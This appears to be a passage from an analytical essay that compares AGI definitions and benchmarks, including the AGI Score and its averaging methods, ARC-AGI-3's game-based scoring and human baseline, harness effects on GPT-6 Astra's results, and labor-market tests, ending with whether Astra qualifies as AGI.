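A worse problem with adding the scores is that the total can hide a severe weakness. A system with nine perfect abilities and no memory storage would score 90%, even though it could not remember a colleague's name from one day to the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors give this example, call the condition "amnesia", and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores.

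The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One zero makes the product zero, so a system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 0%, instead of the 90% it would get from an arithmetic mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between these extremes with a family of averages:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the percentage scores for the ten abilities, and p controls how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak abilities even more. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

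| | Ordinary average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58% because Fourati used an earlier total. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0%, since it scores zero on memory storage. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. That replacement value is arbitrary, and making it a million times smaller would cut the 16% to about 4%.

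The stricter averages are also very sensitive to the weakest ability. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage but otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary average rises by three points, to 61%, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. The larger increase is reasonable if memory limits every other ability, but nobody has shown that it does so by this amount.

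To support the lower figure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. Fourati also accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, so both sides recommend looking at more than the total.

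### Whether human tests work on machines

A test that measures one ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Someone who can repeat a list of numbers backward must have held it in mind. The list stays in a language model's input as text, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of a working memory like ours. Psychologists can check what their tests measure against a century of data on people, but no comparable data exist for AI.

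An AGI Score only adds up abilities, whereas general intelligence in psychology, as Krakauer notes, concerns how abilities correlate. Krakauer also points out that AI developers design their systems with known benchmarks in mind, a feedback loop that ordinary psychological testing doesn't have.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this objection by claiming less for each test. They treat the matrices as a direct measure of abstract reasoning rather than a sign of overall intelligence. They admit that a machine computes an image directly, while a person often needs tools to put a complicated picture on paper, and they include image creation as a rough measure of imagination. This is sensible, but if each test shows only the ability to do that kind of task, then a perfect score shows mastery of a long list of tasks, which may fall short of the versatility the definition requires.

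Hendrycks and his co-authors address more fully the worry that a model has seen the questions before. They write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material very similar to a test. They therefore say graders should rephrase the questions or use new ones of the same kind, and many of the pass marks count only if the system also passes such checks.

They also distinguish solving a dataset from solving the task it represents. For instance, scoring over 85% on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, is necessary but not sufficient for a system to count as good at recognizing images. When a benchmark is no longer useful, graders can replace it with a better one for the same task. The scheme should therefore last longer than a fixed exam, although scores from different years and graders will be harder to compare.

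Some gaps remain even if every test works as intended. The sample questions are in English, and many of those about culture are written as if the test-taker were American. Social skill has no category of its own and is tested only through tasks in other categories, such as answering the question about Mary and her moldy chips or recognizing emotions in faces.

### Scores since October 2025

There appears to be no newer official score, as the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Earlier that year, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running inside software that let it work as an agent, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

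The claims about GPT-6 Astra in September did not produce a score either. The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests for AGI and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover. Even Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, used a different standard. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", Marcus pointed to ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. A system would have to complete at least eight of them. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, since some of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

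In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues called a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year." A year later nobody had reported one, so the forecast seems to have held, but without a full set of results for the newest models, it is hard to say how far below 100% they score. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that Astra would fail at "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do."

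Adam Khoja, another co-author, expects the remaining gaps to close fairly soon. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gives a 50% chance that an AI system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. The essay presents most of the remaining work as business-as-usual research and engineering. His threshold is looser than the definition's, because a system could reach 95% while missing half the points for memory storage.

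## Where the definitions conflict, and what recent results show

### Should acquired knowledge count?

In his 2019 paper, Chollet opposed much of the method that Hendrycks and his co-authors later used in *A Definition of AGI*: giving machines test batteries written for people, treating a hierarchy like CHC theory as a strict template for AI, and using crystallized abilities as evidence of generality. He did admire the care psychologists take to make their tests reliable.

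Tests designed for humans depend on assumptions about the people who take them. Adults with large vocabularies learned the words from conversation and reading, so their scores also reflect something about how well they learn. A language model's training data contains the same words millions of times, so its score mostly reflects what was in that data.

The school subjects in the AGI Score (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) raise the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Without them, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 40% (28 of 70 points) and GPT-4's from 27% to 13% (9 of 70). Hendrycks and his co-authors don't make this calculation. Most of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 came from the other seven abilities, which account for 19 of the 30 points it gained.

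The 40% doesn't measure learning either, because a model also gets much of its skill at speech and images from training data. On-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage are closest to what Chollet cares about, and GPT-5 scored 7 of 20 points on them.

Chollet would rate a machine highly from the start if it knew almost nothing but learned everything as efficiently as a person does. Its AGI Score would stay low until it had been taught. A machine that knew everything in the library but couldn't learn anything new could still earn most of the points on Hendrycks's list.

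Chollet's argument is stronger against using knowledge as a sign of general ability than against including it in a description of a human-level machine. A patient needs a doctor who already knows medicine, however quickly someone else could learn it. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly use their tests to describe such a machine, so they and Chollet disagree a little less than it seems. Both sides also consider it a serious fault if a machine can't keep what it learns.

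### Does passing a learning test show general intelligence?

Chollet's original puzzles remained hard for AI for about five years. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train a model during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

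Top scores on ARC-AGI-2 reached 40–50% by December 2025. In a press article that wjfox and funkervogt shared in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet says he believes OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing to train for the benchmark. He calls this "preemptive brute forcing" because it amounts to guessing every possible task in advance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

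ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers left out words, numbers, and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

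They also tried to make every game new. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. The idea of comparing program lengths comes from Chollet's formula. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private. It made these harder than the 25 public ones and different in kind.

The score for each level depends on how many moves the AI needs:

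Level score = (moves in the human baseline ÷ moves the AI makes)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that needs 20 moves where the human baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Very different performances can produce similar totals. An AI that finishes every level with 26% more moves than the baseline scores 63%, while one that matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and never finishes the fifth scores 67%.

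### Who the human baseline represents

The foundation paid members of the public to play at a test center in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, who each got one attempt at any game they saw. A game qualified only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, although most attempts at the public games failed. The foundation's figures for those games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among players who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

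A score near 100% is therefore well beyond what an ordinary person would get. Such a score is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's insistence on comparing a machine with one person, since no single participant had to be good at all the games.

### From under 1% to 100%

| Model | Released or tested (2026) | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
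| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures for the standard setup come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The two columns differ in the software around the model, known as a harness. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The effect is large enough that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

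*ARC-AGI-3* warned against special harnesses because engineers can write strategies for the games into them. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says its settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", and TNW notes that any developer can use the same features. It seems fair to let a machine keep its reasoning from one move to the next, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

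Astra's score in the standard setup is still the right one to compare with older models' scores. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% in the newer setup with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The Hacker News commenter intenex quotes an estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% in the newer setup. In either setup, the improvement over two months was very large.

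### Whether Astra meets the 2019 definition

In OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

This is good evidence of efficient learning within a game, but it covers only part of Chollet's formula. The moves represent experience, and the unfamiliar games are supposed to supply generalization difficulty. Nobody has measured Astra's priors. The score doesn't account for what the model learned in training or how much it thinks between moves.

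A developer could train a model on a million invented games with colored blocks. The model might then need very few moves in a new game because its training had covered most of the mechanics. Chollet's formula would lower the model's score to account for that knowledge, but ARC-AGI-3's scoring would not. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges this danger and promises to discount such preparation "to the extent possible." Keeping games private makes preparation harder but doesn't rule it out. The human players also had prior knowledge, and many had presumably played video games.

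Chollet's formula doesn't include computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. An employer might care about that difference, but it doesn't affect how much experience Astra or the people needed.

Success on one kind of abstract task may not carry over to others. Two weaker models did well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3, even though both tests come from the same foundation and aim at the same underlying ability. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Astra's success at the games might carry over just as poorly to other tasks.

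Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, raises a similar doubt. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into compact symbolic notes about objects, rules and plans. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs such models of the world, and he welcomes the finding. But he calls their robustness "THE key question" and expects many problems with open-ended tasks outside the test.

### A standard that keeps moving

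Before Astra, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He expected a leading model to master the games in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted them.

It took six months. In a post copied into the discussion under intenex's comment, Chollet wrote that the progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. He was referring to the test, not to when AGI would arrive, but Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought his AGI forecast forward.

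Critics say ARC Prize releases a new test each time AI passes the last one. The foundation replies that when it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target."

This defense is reasonable, because the foundation can introduce a new test without changing its definition. But it means the foundation's tests can only show that a machine is not AGI. Chollet addressed this problem in December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on the original puzzles. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

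The next tests may not follow that rule. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve further. Neither is easy for ordinary people. OpenAI says Astra has already helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240. Most people will never do anything comparable. If AI fails a test of innovation that most people would also fail, it will be hard to argue that the failure shows AI falls short of human-level intelligence.

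### Do cognitive scores track paid work?

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 measure work more directly. One, the Remote Labor Index, by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer about 29 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

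OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Others in the same occupation compare an AI's version with a human's, without knowing which is which. At first, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying just under half the time, while GPT-5 did so about 40% of the time. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of the time.

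Within a few weeks, GPT-5 received an AGI Score of 57%, a GDPval score of about 40% and a Remote Labor Index score of 1.7%. These scores aren't on the same scale, since a model that scores 50% on GDPval is about as good as a professional, while one that scores 50% on the Remote Labor Index fails half its clients. The tasks also differ. GDPval gives the AI one well-described assignment, whereas many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require a finished product made with specialized software. Still, the 1.7% score supports Hendrycks's own warning that the AGI Score doesn't directly predict automation.

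The comparison is incomplete for Astra because OpenAI published no GDPval result for it, as EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article on the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the tables in OpenAI's announcement omit the Remote Labor Index. The tables do include AutomationBench, a test of professional work, on which Astra scored 41.4%, up from Sol's 18.1%.

TNW reports that in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra's overall score was 61, the same as Sol's, even though its ARC-AGI-3 score had risen eightfold. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work projects, enough to win about 61% of head-to-head comparisons, but lost about as many on another test weighted by economic value. A large gain in learning unfamiliar games evidently doesn't bring an equal gain in every kind of work.

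Suppose Astra scored 99.9% on the games and 20% on the Remote Labor Index. This would show that learning short games isn't enough for paid work, but not that Astra learns badly. The index gives an agent no training for the job, so a fast learner could fail because it had never used the animation software. High scores on both wouldn't be conclusive either. Chollet's objection to the labor standard would still apply, since a developer could have trained the model on thousands of freelance projects.

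At the start of 2026, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, proposed a test that partly answers it. A judge designs several days of work for an AI or a skilled person. Both use a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The judge might train the candidate as a call center operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The AI passes if it does the job as well as the skilled person.

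Developers can't easily prepare for Ng's test because the judge chooses the job. The candidate also has to remember its training for days, an ability for which GPT-5 scored zero on Hendrycks's list. But a model may already know a lot about the chosen job, such as call center work. To satisfy Chollet, the judge would have to pick a job that is new to the candidate, perhaps an invented one, and measure how much training the candidate needed.

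### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

Brockman's claim in September that OpenAI had reached AGI gets a different answer under each definition.

The claim lacks evidence under the OpenAI Charter's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra has scores on only a few work tests, which cover a small part of the economy and almost none of its physical labor. Nobody has shown that Astra couldn't do most of the remaining computer work, but the burden of proof is on whoever announces AGI.

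Chollet's 2019 paper sets no threshold for AGI, so this section uses the foundation's later definition, which requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has met the efficiency requirement for one class of games with fixed rules and clear goals, which is far short of "any skill". Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports.

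To count as AGI under Hendrycks's definition, Astra would need full marks on all ten abilities, and it probably doesn't have them. When Astra didn't answer a question correctly on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, down from 92% for Sol. This suggests that it would lose points on accurate recall. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Hendrycks and his co-authors would call this useful feature a capability contortion and not count it as memory. If Astra has no other way to store new experiences, it can't score above 90%, however well it does on the other abilities.

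Forrester says that AGI has arrived, in a first stage it calls "competent". It describes a competent system as one that works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, and can identify gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. Astra may well fit that description. But a system that needs close supervision in a single domain isn't general by the definitions of the Charter, Chollet or Hendrycks.
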